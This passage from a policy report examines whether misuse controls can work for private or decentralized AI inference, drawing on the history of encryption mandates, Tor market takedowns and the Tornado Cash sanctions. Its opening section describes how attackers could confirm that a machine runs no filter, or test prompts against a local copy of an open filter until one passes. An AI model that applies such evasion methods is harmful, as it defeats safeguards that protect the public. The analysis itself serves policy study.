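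Users could also refuse the filter. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a system that lets the user's software decide which fingerprints to accept before it sends anything. This protects careful customers from tampered machines, but it would also let someone planning an attack confirm that a machine has no filter before using it, if the network admits such machines. If it doesn't, someone could start a rival network without the filter, as they could to avoid identity checks.

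The financial incentives mostly favor the rival. A blocked request is likely to earn the machine's owner less than an answered one, and false alarms annoy honest customers. NEAR AI's decision to offer cybersecurity models without refusals to every account suggests demand for fewer restrictions. But some owners would probably welcome a filter, because they don't want the police to trace an attack to their home. With a TEE they can't read the prompts, so a filter would be their only protection against serving a criminal. Businesses that build products on the network might want one too.

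Unless the network could link a user's requests, an attested filter would also have no record of earlier attempts, so best-of-N attacks would be a serious problem. With an open filter such as OpenAI's, attackers could even run a copy at home, try variations of a prompt until one passed, and send only that one to the network.

The deposits that Crapis and Buterin propose could discourage attempts on the network itself. If every blocked request cost $20, 300 failed attempts would cost $6,000. But with the 0.1 percent error rate assumed above, an honest user would also lose $20 about once every 1,000 requests. The network would have to forgive occasional flags, so it would need to keep a count of each user's flags, which would make that user's requests somewhat easier to link.

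A network's developers could thus require a filter if they wanted one, and it would probably stop careless users but not determined ones.

### What Ansari's ratings add

Ansari's survey includes several of the methods above, such as output filters, account tracing and attestation. It finds a commercial basis for fifteen of its twenty methods, but the standard is modest. A method qualifies if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, even if nobody has turned it into a reliable tool for regulators.

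Ansari also rates each method against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine four roles (the model's developer, the company that deploys it, the end user, and someone who modifies it) with three levels of capability. Excluding pairs where the method doesn't apply, 38 of the 154 ratings are "adequate," 68 are "partial" and 48 are "inadequate." Output filters are adequate against two adversaries, partly effective against five and inadequate against five.

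None of the 38 "adequate" ratings is against a deployer with a state's resources. Fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) removes controls inside the model, such as refusals. Controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning, but only while people use the platform that applies them.

These ratings are largely one person's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty methods, chosen at random, and agreed on five but was one step more cautious on a four-step scale for the other two. Ansari reports a kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as a perfect score, and this version counts small disagreements less than large ones. A stricter version gives 0.53, and seven cases are too few for either figure to be precise. The second rater checked only how ready the methods were for use, not how well they would hold up against an adversary, which matters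 most for premise 4.

Some of the ratings are already becoming outdated. They are based on company documents from May 2026, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented any confidential inference. Ansari expected attested inference to become available in roughly two to three years, but OpenAI was testing a version of it six months later.

### Is misuse moving to models that nobody monitors?

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that cyberattacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented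 nearly all of them.

This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but weaker evidence that monitoring drove them there. They may have chosen open models because they are cheap. Showing that misuse is moving would require following attackers from monitored services to open models, or at least comparing how many use each before and after a company tightened its checks. Attackers who buy resold access still use company-monitored models, but under someone else's account. The statement also concerns open models in general, most of which run on ordinary servers, so it is little evidence about anonymous networks.

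The most dangerous models remain hosted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. An attacker who wants to use Astra has to get past OpenAI's safeguards or steal its weights. AISI estimated that open models are four to seven months behind in cyber. If that gap holds, monitoring a new hosted model gives defenders about that long to fix the flaws it can find before an unmonitored model can find them too.

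Evidence from biology also raises doubt about how much harm access to a model adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the models it tested were more than a year old by late 2026. It also measured the effect of AI help in general, not the effect of removing a monitor.

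Cyberattacks seem more worrying in this respect, because a model can carry out much of the work itself. GLM-5.3 did so in the Firefox test, and no provider would have been watching someone who ran it on their own server.

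## What the conflicts over encryption show

Governments have tried for more than thirty years to keep access to encrypted calls, messages and files. Their attempts are the closest precedent for regulating inference that only the user can read. They are also relevant to premise 5, because investigators looked for other points of control whenever an attempt failed.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992, AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls on an ordinary phone line. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded AT&T to switch to a new system from the National Security Agency (NSA). The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, encrypted calls strongly but left the government a spare key. Engineers call this *key escrow*. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how it worked:

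1. Before a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block held the chip's serial number, the key for that call (locked with a second key unique to the chip) and a 16-bit checksum, a short code for detecting errors.
2. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt the call unless the checksum was right.
3. Police who recorded the call could open the block with a key common to all Clipper chips and read the serial number.
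4. Two escrow agencies each supplied a share of that chip's own key.
5. Police combined the shares, unlocked the key for the call, and decrypted the call.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's laboratories, found a way around this in 1994. The receiving chip could test the checksum but couldn't tell whether the block contained the real key. Because the checksum was only 16 bits long, a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. At an assumed 25 tries a second, finding one takes about 44 minutes. A caller could then use the NSA's strong cipher with any Clipper phone while leaving police with a useless block.

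NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and was strictly voluntary. But criminals had no reason to use a voluntary system. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. Software could already encrypt almost for free, while AT&T's Clipper phones cost over $1,000 each. No other company released a full product. The government tried again with schemes it called "key recovery" and gave up by the end of the decade.

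### Export controls and the Bernstein case

The government had more power over companies that wanted to sell abroad. Americans could legally encrypt whatever they liked, but US law classed encryption products as munitions, so exporting them required a license. The rule even covered free software that anyone could download. According to Blaze, this discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products at all.

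Some companies sold products with weaker encryption abroad. Netscape's export browser used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one of these keys in eight days by trying possible values on idle computers.

The controls were much less effective against individuals. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, since the rules didn't restrict printed text.

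Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999, reasoning that programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, so Bernstein never won a binding precedent. Software companies had lobbied hard for the change because they were losing sales to foreign competitors.

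Export controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for most of a decade, while determined people used PGP. The controls also did damage after they ended. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which by then took only hours to break.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but couldn't unlock it, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit. A computer could then have quickly tried all 10,000 four-digit codes.

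Apple refused, arguing that the same software could open other phones and that other governments would ask for it. Six weeks later, the FBI dropped the case because a contractor had found a way to unlock the phone. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that poor coordination inside the FBI had delayed its search for outside help.

The contractor's method solved the FBI's immediate problem without an order that weakened anyone else's phone. But it was expensive and worked only on certain phone models, so it did not give the FBI the general power it wanted.

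### Device scanning and the orders to Apple

Since 2021, much of the dispute has been about *device-side scanning*, in which software checks content on the user's own device before encrypting it or after decrypting it. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos bound for its iCloud storage service with a list of known child-abuse images. Researchers soon produced harmless pictures that the matching software confused with other images. Apple postponed the plan and dropped it in December 2022. At the same time, it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices, which Apple can't access.

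Britain objected to that option and in early 2025 gave Apple a *technical capability notice*, a secret order to keep the ability to help investigators. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users that February. Constantin (2026) reports in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* that the first demand failed under American pressure and that Britain then issued another covering only British users.

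On November 19, 2026, a tribunal confirmed for the first time that Apple had received a notice. It will consider whether the notice is lawful in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Two days after the ruling, users outside Britain could still turn on the option (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). Britain has therefore changed what Apple offers its British customers, but a criminal there can still encrypt a backup with other software.

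In 2022, the European Commission proposed requiring services to search all users' content for child abuse, including encrypted messages. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes how the member states rejected compulsory scanning in favor of voluntary scanning, while the European Parliament wanted compulsory searches of suspects only. A temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning lapsed on April 3, 2026, but some large companies kept scanning.

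Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), excludes messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied." The words "will be" also exclude scanning a message on the phone before encrypting it.

Negotiators provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law too, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). That agreement now looks less secure because Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, proposes dropping the explicit protection from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to a document leaked on December 1 (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). The German Bar Association warns that this could lead to scanning on devices. Nearly 600 scientists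 have signed a letter against the plans, according to the campaigner and former member of parliament Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The negotiators are due to finish on December 8.

### The case against mandated access, and the replies

The best-known technical case against such mandates comes from a group of cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze. They first made it in a 1997 report on key recovery. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*, extended it to the demands that led up to the San Bernardino case. They have four main objections:

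- Good systems delete each conversation's key after use, so that a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. Guaranteed access means keeping keys or adding another way in.
- The added complexity is likely to create flaws that are hard to detect.
- Whoever holds the access keys becomes a target. Around 2004, intruders used the built-in wiretapping functions of Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.
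- If one government can demand access, others will too, and a company that operates worldwide would have to decide which of them to obey.

In 2021, many of the same researchers examined device-side scanning in *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Scanning leaves the encryption intact, but they argued that it amounts to bulk interception because it checks everyone, whether or not they are under suspicion. Whoever controls the list of forbidden content could also extend it, and users would struggle to tell what was on it.

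Law enforcement's most basic reply is that warrants should apply online as they do elsewhere. A judge can authorize a search of a home, a parcel or a car, a British government spokesperson told Martin, and "The online world is no different." The principle is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the engineering problem. Police can open one parcel without making the others less secure, but building a way to read one user's encrypted messages weakens the protection for everyone on the same system.

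In 2018, two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proposed that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat. No one would have to store spare decryption keys, but the company's app would have to deceive users about who was in the conversation. The officials also argued that criminals wouldn't simply switch services once they knew about such a scheme.

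The same year, the computer scientist Stefan Savage proposed a more limited design, for seized phones only. Police would need the manufacturer's help and would have to hold the phone for a set period before they could unlock it. Nobody could use this method remotely, secretly or on millions of phones at once, which answers much of the objection about mass surveillance. Thieves could still try to steal the manufacturer's secrets, and a repressive government that seized a phone could demand the same help.

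The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection organization, replies that scanning for known images is effective, already in use and preserves privacy. Such scanning is easier to defend than searching for new images or for adults grooming children, because those searches rely on uncertain predictions. The technical argument shows that access weakens security, but how much depends on the design, and engineering can't settle how much security is worth giving up to catch more offenders.

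### What investigators did instead

Annual wiretap figures from American courts show that encryption has become a much bigger obstacle. In 2010, police encountered encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting evidence, which Blaze found reassuring. The later figures come from The Washington Times (2016), the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder and the federal judiciary's website, U.S. Courts.

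| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Wiretaps police couldn't decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

Judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, so encryption now defeats more than a quarter of them. That share may understate the problem. When critics cited the low counts in 2015, an FBI official replied that agents don't pursue a wiretap if they expect encryption, according to The Intercept's *FBI keeps telling purely theoretical encryption horror stories* (2015).

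Blaze's explanation of how investigators adapt has held up better than his figures. He argues that encryption stops them from reading everyone's traffic in bulk, but that a suspect's messages usually exist in readable form on some device. Investigators also have metadata, such as who called whom, when and from where. They seize phones and extract the data with commercial tools, or use a warrant to get backups from cloud companies. Britain cared so much about Advanced Data Protection because it blocks access to those backups.

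Police also took over encrypted services. EncroChat sold modified phones to about 60,000 users, many of them drug traffickers. French police found its servers in a data center in Roubaix. In spring 2020, with Dutch help, they sent malware to the phones that copied users' messages. By June 2023, Europol had counted 6,558 arrests and almost €900 million seized or frozen.

The FBI went further with ANOM, an encrypted phone service that it secretly ran through an informant. ANOM attached a hidden key to every message and sent a copy to a server where investigators could read it. This was key escrow, much like Clipper, but hidden from customers. Police collected 27 million messages from about 12,000 devices and had arrested more than 800 people when they revealed the operation in June 2021.

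Defendants challenged both operations. British courts generally can't use intercepted calls or messages as evidence, but the Court of Appeal allowed the EncroChat messages in 2021 because the malware had copied them from storage on the phones, not during transmission. The EU's highest court held in 2024 that German prosecutors could request the data from France without a judge's approval. It also held that courts must disregard such evidence if defendants can't effectively respond to it and it would weigh heavily in the verdict. That rule matters because France kept the details of the malware secret. In Australia, parliament passed a law in 2024 to protect the ANOM evidence, and the High Court upheld it a year later.

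### How far inference resembles encryption

Encryption needs very little computation. At roughly 20 operations per byte, a phone can encrypt a 1,000-token message of about 5,000 characters with 100,000 operations. A model with 70 billion parameters needs more than a billion times as many operations to write that message. One of the main lessons of Clipper therefore doesn't apply to the largest models. Clipper failed partly because it made customers buy special hardware for something software could do for free. Anyone who runs Kimi K3 already has to buy or rent expensive chips, so a government rule attached to those chips would add comparatively little to the cost.

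Encryption software also has more potential suppliers than leading AI models. A competent programmer can build an encryption app from published standards, whereas only a few developers can train a leading model, and a government can find most of them. Both advantages for governments diminish as models get smaller. A 35-billion-parameter model that runs on a desktop computer is already closer to PGP than to Kimi K3 in how hard it is to control.

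Governments can't recall open model weights once they are published, just as the US government couldn't recall PGP. But a good cipher from the 1990s still protects messages today, while an open model falls behind the frontier within months. The model remains as capable as it was, but defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that attackers might exploit with it. Controlling the next release is therefore still worthwhile even though the last one can't be recalled.

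Encryption mostly hides what people already know or plan, while inference can give someone an ability they didn't have, such as a working exploit. That gives governments a stronger reason to regulate the supply of models than they had to regulate encryption. The free-speech objection may also be weaker, since the judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and nobody reads billions of weights that way. The privacy objection is just as strong, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't put in a letter.

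The case against mandated access therefore applies fully to any order that would let officials read confidential prompts. A spare key to a trusted execution environment would attract thieves and other governments, and small AI hosts have already protected secrets badly. A misuse filter inside the protected hardware needs no spare key. It does resemble device-side scanning, and whoever controls it could extend it to, for example, political speech. But a messaging service only carries what its users write, whereas a model's host produces the answer. Declining to produce an exploit is more like a shopkeeper refusing a sale than a postal worker opening a letter. That distinction disappears if the filter must also report users to the police.

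In both fields, rules affect compliant firms first. Apple changed its service in Britain, but EncroChat's customers were already paying to avoid companies like Apple. The evidence is mixed on the GCHQ officials' prediction that criminals wouldn't simply switch services. After police broke up another encrypted phone service, Sky ECC, in March 2021, criminals did switch to ANOM, an FBI-run service that grew from about 3,000 active users to 9,000.

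Users give up more by switching services in AI than in messaging. A messaging app from an obscure company can encrypt as well as Apple's, but someone who leaves a monitored AI service for an anonymous network usually gets a weaker model. Rules for the leading AI companies should therefore achieve more than similar rules for messaging companies did, as long as the weights of the best models stay closed.

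Infiltration would also work fairly well against decentralized networks. Police could contribute machines to one, or run an "uncensored" private AI service as the FBI ran ANOM. Attestation might expose them to a careful user, but thousands of criminals trusted ANOM without such a check. Bulk hacking like the EncroChat operation would be harder to justify. Police could argue that most of EncroChat's users were criminals, but they couldn't argue that about a network people use mainly for homework and programming.

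Investigators would also have fewer places to look for a copy of the text. Police can seize the phone of a message's sender or recipient, or persuade one of them to talk, but only one person is behind a prompt. If that person runs the model at home, there is no service to infiltrate, and the only copy may be on a computer that the police have no reason to search.

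## What enforcement against Tor and cryptocurrency mixers achieved

French police could take over EncroChat because a company ran it from servers in one data center. Tor is harder to seize because thousands of volunteers run its relays independently. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency *mixer*, which pools many people's money so that outsiders can't match deposits to withdrawals. It is harder still to seize because its core is a program on the Ethereum blockchain that even its developers can no longer change. Governments have acted against Tor sites and mixers for more than a decade, and the results bear on premise 5, that no other point of control can replace identity checks, thresholds and monitoring.

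### The drug markets on Tor

Tor can hide a website as well as its visitors. A site hidden this way, called an *onion service*, has an address that works only inside Tor, and visitors reach it through relays without learning where its server is. Silk Road, which opened in early 2011, was an onion service that sold mostly illegal drugs for bitcoin.

The FBI arrested Silk Road's operator, Ross Ulbricht, in a San Francisco library in October 2013. A tax investigator had found an early post promoting the site on a public forum, and the same user had later given out an email address containing Ulbricht's full name. The FBI had also found the site's server in Iceland and copied it. The FBI said a faulty login page had revealed the server's address, but several security researchers doubted this. Ulbricht was logged in as administrator when agents seized his laptop, which held a diary and the site's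 financial records. A judge sentenced him to life in prison in 2015. President Trump pardoned him in January 2025 (Jones, 2025, *Trump's Pardoned Favorite Drug Dealer Ross Ulbricht, Wonksplained*).

Former Silk Road staff opened Silk Road 2.0 about five weeks after the arrest. One of its new staff members was an undercover agent, and its later operator had used his personal email address to rent a server. In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed Silk Road 2.0 and other sites in Operation Onymous, and arrested 17 people. Europol first announced that it had taken down more than 400 onion services. A later count came to 27 websites, because many sites had several addresses.

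At least one Silk Road 2.0 case relied on a weakness in Tor itself. For five months in 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran more than 100 relays that marked passing traffic, which let the researchers recognize it elsewhere in the network. A judge later confirmed that investigators had subpoenaed a suspect's IP address obtained through this research. Tor's developers removed the relays in July 2014 and fixed the flaw.

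By 2017 the largest darknet market was AlphaBay, which the US Justice Department said had more than 200,000 users and 250,000 listings for drugs and toxic chemicals. Its founder, Alexandre Cazes, had left a personal email address in the site's early welcome messages. Thai police arrested him on July 5.

Dutch police were already running AlphaBay's competitor Hansa when their American partners closed AlphaBay. A security company had told them about one of Hansa's servers, and they identified two administrators in Germany from old chat logs on it. A bitcoin payment then led them to the site's new servers in Lithuania. The police secretly ran Hansa for 27 days. New registrations rose about eightfold as AlphaBay's customers looked for a replacement. The police recorded passwords and messages and collected about 10,000 delivery addresses outside the Netherlands.

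Tor kept running throughout, growing from fewer than 5,000 relays when Silk Road closed to more than 6,000 in 2015. Most of its users had no connection with the markets. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson estimated in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (2020) that only 6.7 percent of users visited onion services on an average day. The rest were browsing ordinary websites, so the closure of a drug market gave them no reason to leave. Even if every visitor to onion services had left for good, the pool of users that makes each one hard to identify would have shrunk by only a fifteenth.

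Some governments have targeted the network instead. Russia, which then had about 15 percent of Tor's users, began blocking it in December 2021. Many Russians switched to *bridges*, relays that Tor does not list publicly. Blocking made Tor harder to use in Russia but had little effect on the network elsewhere.

### How quickly the markets recovered

Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, repeatedly downloaded the pages of 16 markets between 2013 and 2015 and counted each customer review as a sale. Silk Road's sales were roughly $300,000 a day in the months before its closure. Within a few months of the closure, its successors' combined sales exceeded that amount, and they then mostly ranged from $300,000 to $500,000 a day. Since some buyers leave no review, the true totals were probably higher.

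Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, compared activity before and after Operation Onymous. Many dealers retired and sales fell, but the effect was limited in time and scope. A lasting shortage of drugs should have raised prices, but they didn't rise. The operation had also missed two of the largest markets, Agora and Evolution, so buyers could move to them. Evolution's own operators closed it in March 2015 and disappeared with about $12 million of their customers' bitcoin.

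*Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) followed bitcoin payments to 31 markets over most of a decade. After a closure, total trade typically recovered in about nine days, as customers moved together to whichever market was already popular. Closing one market therefore rarely kept its customers from buying elsewhere. A full recovery doesn't prove that an operation had no effect, though, because these studies can't show how much trade would have grown without police action.

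The Hansa takedown may have had a more lasting effect. *Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) tracked sellers who moved to the next large site, Dream Market. Sellers from Hansa were more likely than sellers from AlphaBay to start again under new names, giving up the customer ratings they had earned. Dutch police had run Hansa before closing it, so its sellers had good reason to think that the police had their old identities. An ordinary seizure doesn't make sellers distrust their own records in this way.

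### The people who run relays

The last relay on a Tor connection, the *exit relay*, contacts the website for the user. The website therefore records the exit operator's IP address, and police who trace a crime to that address may search the home of someone who had nothing to do with the crime. Seattle police searched a couple's home for this reason in 2016 and left without arresting anyone or taking any equipment.

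In 2017, Russian authorities jailed the mathematician Dmitry Bogatov and then kept him under house arrest after someone used his Tor exit relay to post calls for unrest. They dropped the charges the next year. An Austrian court did convict an exit operator, William Weber, in 2014 of helping to distribute child abuse images, and gave him a three-month suspended sentence. The court relied partly on chat messages in which he had recommended his services for hosting such images, so the case is weak evidence that running a relay is itself a crime.

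In most democracies, the law favors relay operators. The EU's Digital Services Act protects a "mere conduit," a service that transmits other people's information without starting the transmission, choosing its recipients or changing the content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, believes that running a relay is legal in the United States and has told operators it knows of nobody prosecuted there for it, but it advises against running exit relays at home. Legal protection does not spare operators the inconvenience and expense of an investigation. In August 2024, German police searched the home of a board member of a relay association.

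A decentralized AI network could have both kinds of participant. In PlanetServe, the users' computers that pass along requests resemble Tor relays, and the same protection might cover them. But a machine that runs the model produces the answer, so its owner would have trouble claiming to be a mere conduit, even if a trusted execution environment keeps the owner from reading any of the text.

### Mixers that held their customers' money

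Every bitcoin payment appears on a public ledger, so criminals who receive bitcoin have a reason to hide where it came from. A *custodial* mixer takes possession of its customers' coins and later pays out different ones. Its operator needs a server and a stock of coins, and police can seize both.

German and American authorities shut down the cryptocurrency mixer ChipMixer in March 2023, seizing its servers, seven terabytes of data and about €44 million in bitcoin. Europol estimated that ChipMixer had handled 152,000 bitcoins since 2017, worth about €2.7 billion, much of it linked to crime.

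Bitcoin Fog operated from 2011 to 2021 and handled more than 1.2 million bitcoins, worth about $400 million at the time of the transactions. Investigators identified its operator, Roman Sterlingov, partly from payments he made in 2011 to set up its web address. A jury convicted him in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. An appeals court in Washington has since upheld the conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence reliable enough and his conduct sufficiently tied to Washington, although he lived in Sweden.

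### A mixer that nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash works without a custodian. Instead, a smart contract holds the money and pays it out to anyone who can prove a right to it:

1. The user chooses a pool with a fixed deposit, such as 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency), and pays in that amount along with a code derived from a secret number.
2. The user waits while other people deposit and withdraw the same amount.
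3. The user's software submits a zero-knowledge proof that the user knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. A serial number prevents a second withdrawal.
4. The contract pays 1 ETH to a new address with no link to the old one.

The new address has no money to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, so a third party called a relayer can submit the withdrawal in return for a small share of it.

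The depositors in a pool form its anonymity set, so how well the pool protects them depends on how many people use it. In 2020, the developers gave up their ability to change the contracts, so stopping the contracts would require changing Ethereum itself.

Criminals used Tornado Cash too. In early 2022, North Korea's Lazarus Group stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a blockchain project, and sent stolen tokens through the mixer, according to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025). On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. It said people had used the service to launder more than $7 billion. That was close to everything the service had ever handled, but Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had identified about $1.5 billion as the proceeds of crime.

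The contracts kept working, and anyone who knew how could still use them directly, but companies reacted within days. The project's websites went offline, some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers involving the sanctioned addresses, and the code-hosting site GitHub removed the source code. Circle, which issues USDC, froze about $75,000 of the currency held in the contracts.

### What the sanctions did to users

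Few decentralized services have left such detailed records of a government's attempt to stop them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, compares average weekly activity before and after the announcement, using every deposit and withdrawal in the four ETH pools from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Change |
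|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Total transactions on Tornado Cash fell by 72 percent after the sanctions and stayed low until the data ended 16 months later. The number of transactions fell in every pool, but the 100 ETH pool lost the most value, about 16,300 ETH a week. The sanctions seem to have come as a surprise, since the price of TORN, the token that lets holders vote on the project, reached a local peak the day before the announcement and then fell about 60 percent within days. The price fell 40 percent when a hacker took over the voting system in May 2023, but it soon recovered.

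Some of the lost activity may have had other causes. All four pools were sanctioned at once, so the study has no unsanctioned pool for comparison, and its estimates of transaction numbers don't adjust for that year's slump in cryptocurrency prices. The standard errors reported for the separate pools, around 10^-14, are an artifact of grouping the data into only four pools and don't reflect the real uncertainty. But a general slump is unlikely to have cut use so sharply in the week of the announcement.

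Many users withdrew their deposits from Tornado Cash's pools right after the sanctions announcement, but the balances then grew again. On average over the whole period after the sanctions, the 0.1 ETH pool held 1,538 more deposits than before, the 1 ETH pool 575 more and the 10 ETH pool 163 more. Only the 100 ETH pool shrank, by 43 deposits. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash remained viable as a privacy tool.

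That conclusion needs qualification because, in total value, the three smaller pools gained about 2,360 ETH between them while the largest lost about 4,310. The average for the earlier period includes the months in 2020 when the pools were still filling up, which makes the later balances look better, although the study's charts show some of them near or above their earlier peaks. A deposit that sits untouched for a year also provides weaker cover than a new one, because many people withdraw soon after depositing and an observer will suspect recent depositors first. After the sanctions, someone who waited a week before withdrawing had about 300 new deposits for cover across all the pools, compared with about 1,200 before.

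This affects large-scale launderers more than people moving small sums. At $3,000 per ETH, moving $600 million would take 2,000 deposits of 100 ETH. That is more than six times what the four pools together received in an average week after the sanctions, so the launderer's own deposits would make up most of those they were trying to hide among.

Brownworth and colleagues could count addresses but not identify their users, and one person can use many addresses, so the data can't show whether criminals left at the same rate as everyone else. There is some evidence that criminals didn't leave for good. After the sanctions, the Lazarus Group moved to a custodial mixer called Sinbad, which authorities seized in November 2023. In March 2024, Elliptic reported that the group had resumed using Tornado Cash, sending it more than $23 million from a recent theft.

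### The people who assemble the ledger

A transaction takes effect only when it enters a *block*, a batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its ledger about every 12 seconds. Specialists called *builders* choose which transactions go into the blocks they assemble. For each block, a randomly chosen *proposer* accepts one of the builders' offers. The proposer can see who built a block and how much the builder will pay, but not which transactions it contains. So builders and proposers could enforce the sanctions even though nobody could alter the contracts.

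Brownworth and colleagues call a block "non-cooperative" if it contains a Tornado Cash transaction. They avoid the word "illegal" because the sanctions mostly bind Americans, and they can't tell anyone's nationality from the data. Twelve builders made about 79 percent of the blocks in the sample. At first, the sanctions had no visible effect on these builders as a group. The non-cooperative share of blocks rose from about 0.7 percent in September 2022 to about 1.4 percent in August 2023, according to the study's fitted trend.

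On August 17, 2023, a federal court in Texas ruled that the sanctions were lawful. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. The study treats the ruling as the probable cause, on the grounds that it removed doubts about OFAC's authority. But on August 23, prosecutors also announced criminal charges against two of the mixer's developers, which may well have alarmed builders more than a civil ruling. The two events were six days apart, so the data can't separate their effects. Both raised the legal risk, and most large builders responded to it.

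Nearly all of the transactions that the major builders still accepted went through one company, Titan Builder, which built 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks from February to December 2023. Across all builders, the share of non-cooperative blocks fell by 0.18 percentage points after the ruling, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Without the two builders that had the most non-cooperative blocks, the share fell by 0.79 points, or about two thirds.

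Brownworth and colleagues call Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile because it depends on one builder, Titan. But one willing builder was nearly enough for users. A transaction that only Titan accepts waits an average of nine or ten blocks, or about two minutes, which is a minor annoyance to someone who may leave a deposit in the pool for weeks. If Titan had also stopped accepting these transactions, users would have had to wait longer for much smaller builders or for proposers who assemble their own blocks, though new builders could have entered the market.

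No large proposer changed its practice. The top two, who proposed about 40 percent of all blocks, regularly accepted non-cooperative ones. Others never did during the period, which shows that a proposer can avoid sanctioned transactions by choosing the right builders. Non-cooperative blocks paid 15 to 23 percent less in priority fees, which users add to have their transactions processed sooner. From this, the study infers that proposers who accepted these blocks acted on principle rather than for money.

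The fees don't quite prove that. A proposer who considers every offer can always take the highest, while one who refuses some builders will sometimes miss it. Considering every offer is therefore more profitable, even if the average non-cooperative block pays less. It is also the least work, so indifference would explain the proposers' behavior about as well as principle does.

### Can a government sanction a program?

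Six Ethereum users had sued the Treasury a month after the sanctions, losing in Texas but winning on appeal. On November 26, 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC had exceeded its powers, which allow it to block the property of foreign persons or groups. The court reasoned that property can be owned, and that an owner can keep others out. More than 1,000 volunteers had taken part in the procedure that permanently removed anyone's control over the contracts, so nobody could exclude any user, including sanctioned North Koreans. The contracts were therefore not property. The judges acknowledged the government's concern about criminals but left it to Congress to update a law written before the internet.

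The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on March 21, 2025, and a month later the Texas court barred the department from enforcing the original designation. The ruling covers only smart contracts that nobody controls, so it doesn't extend to a service whose operator can change or stop it. It also interprets only one sanctions law and doesn't protect a program's developers from criminal charges.

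### The developers in court

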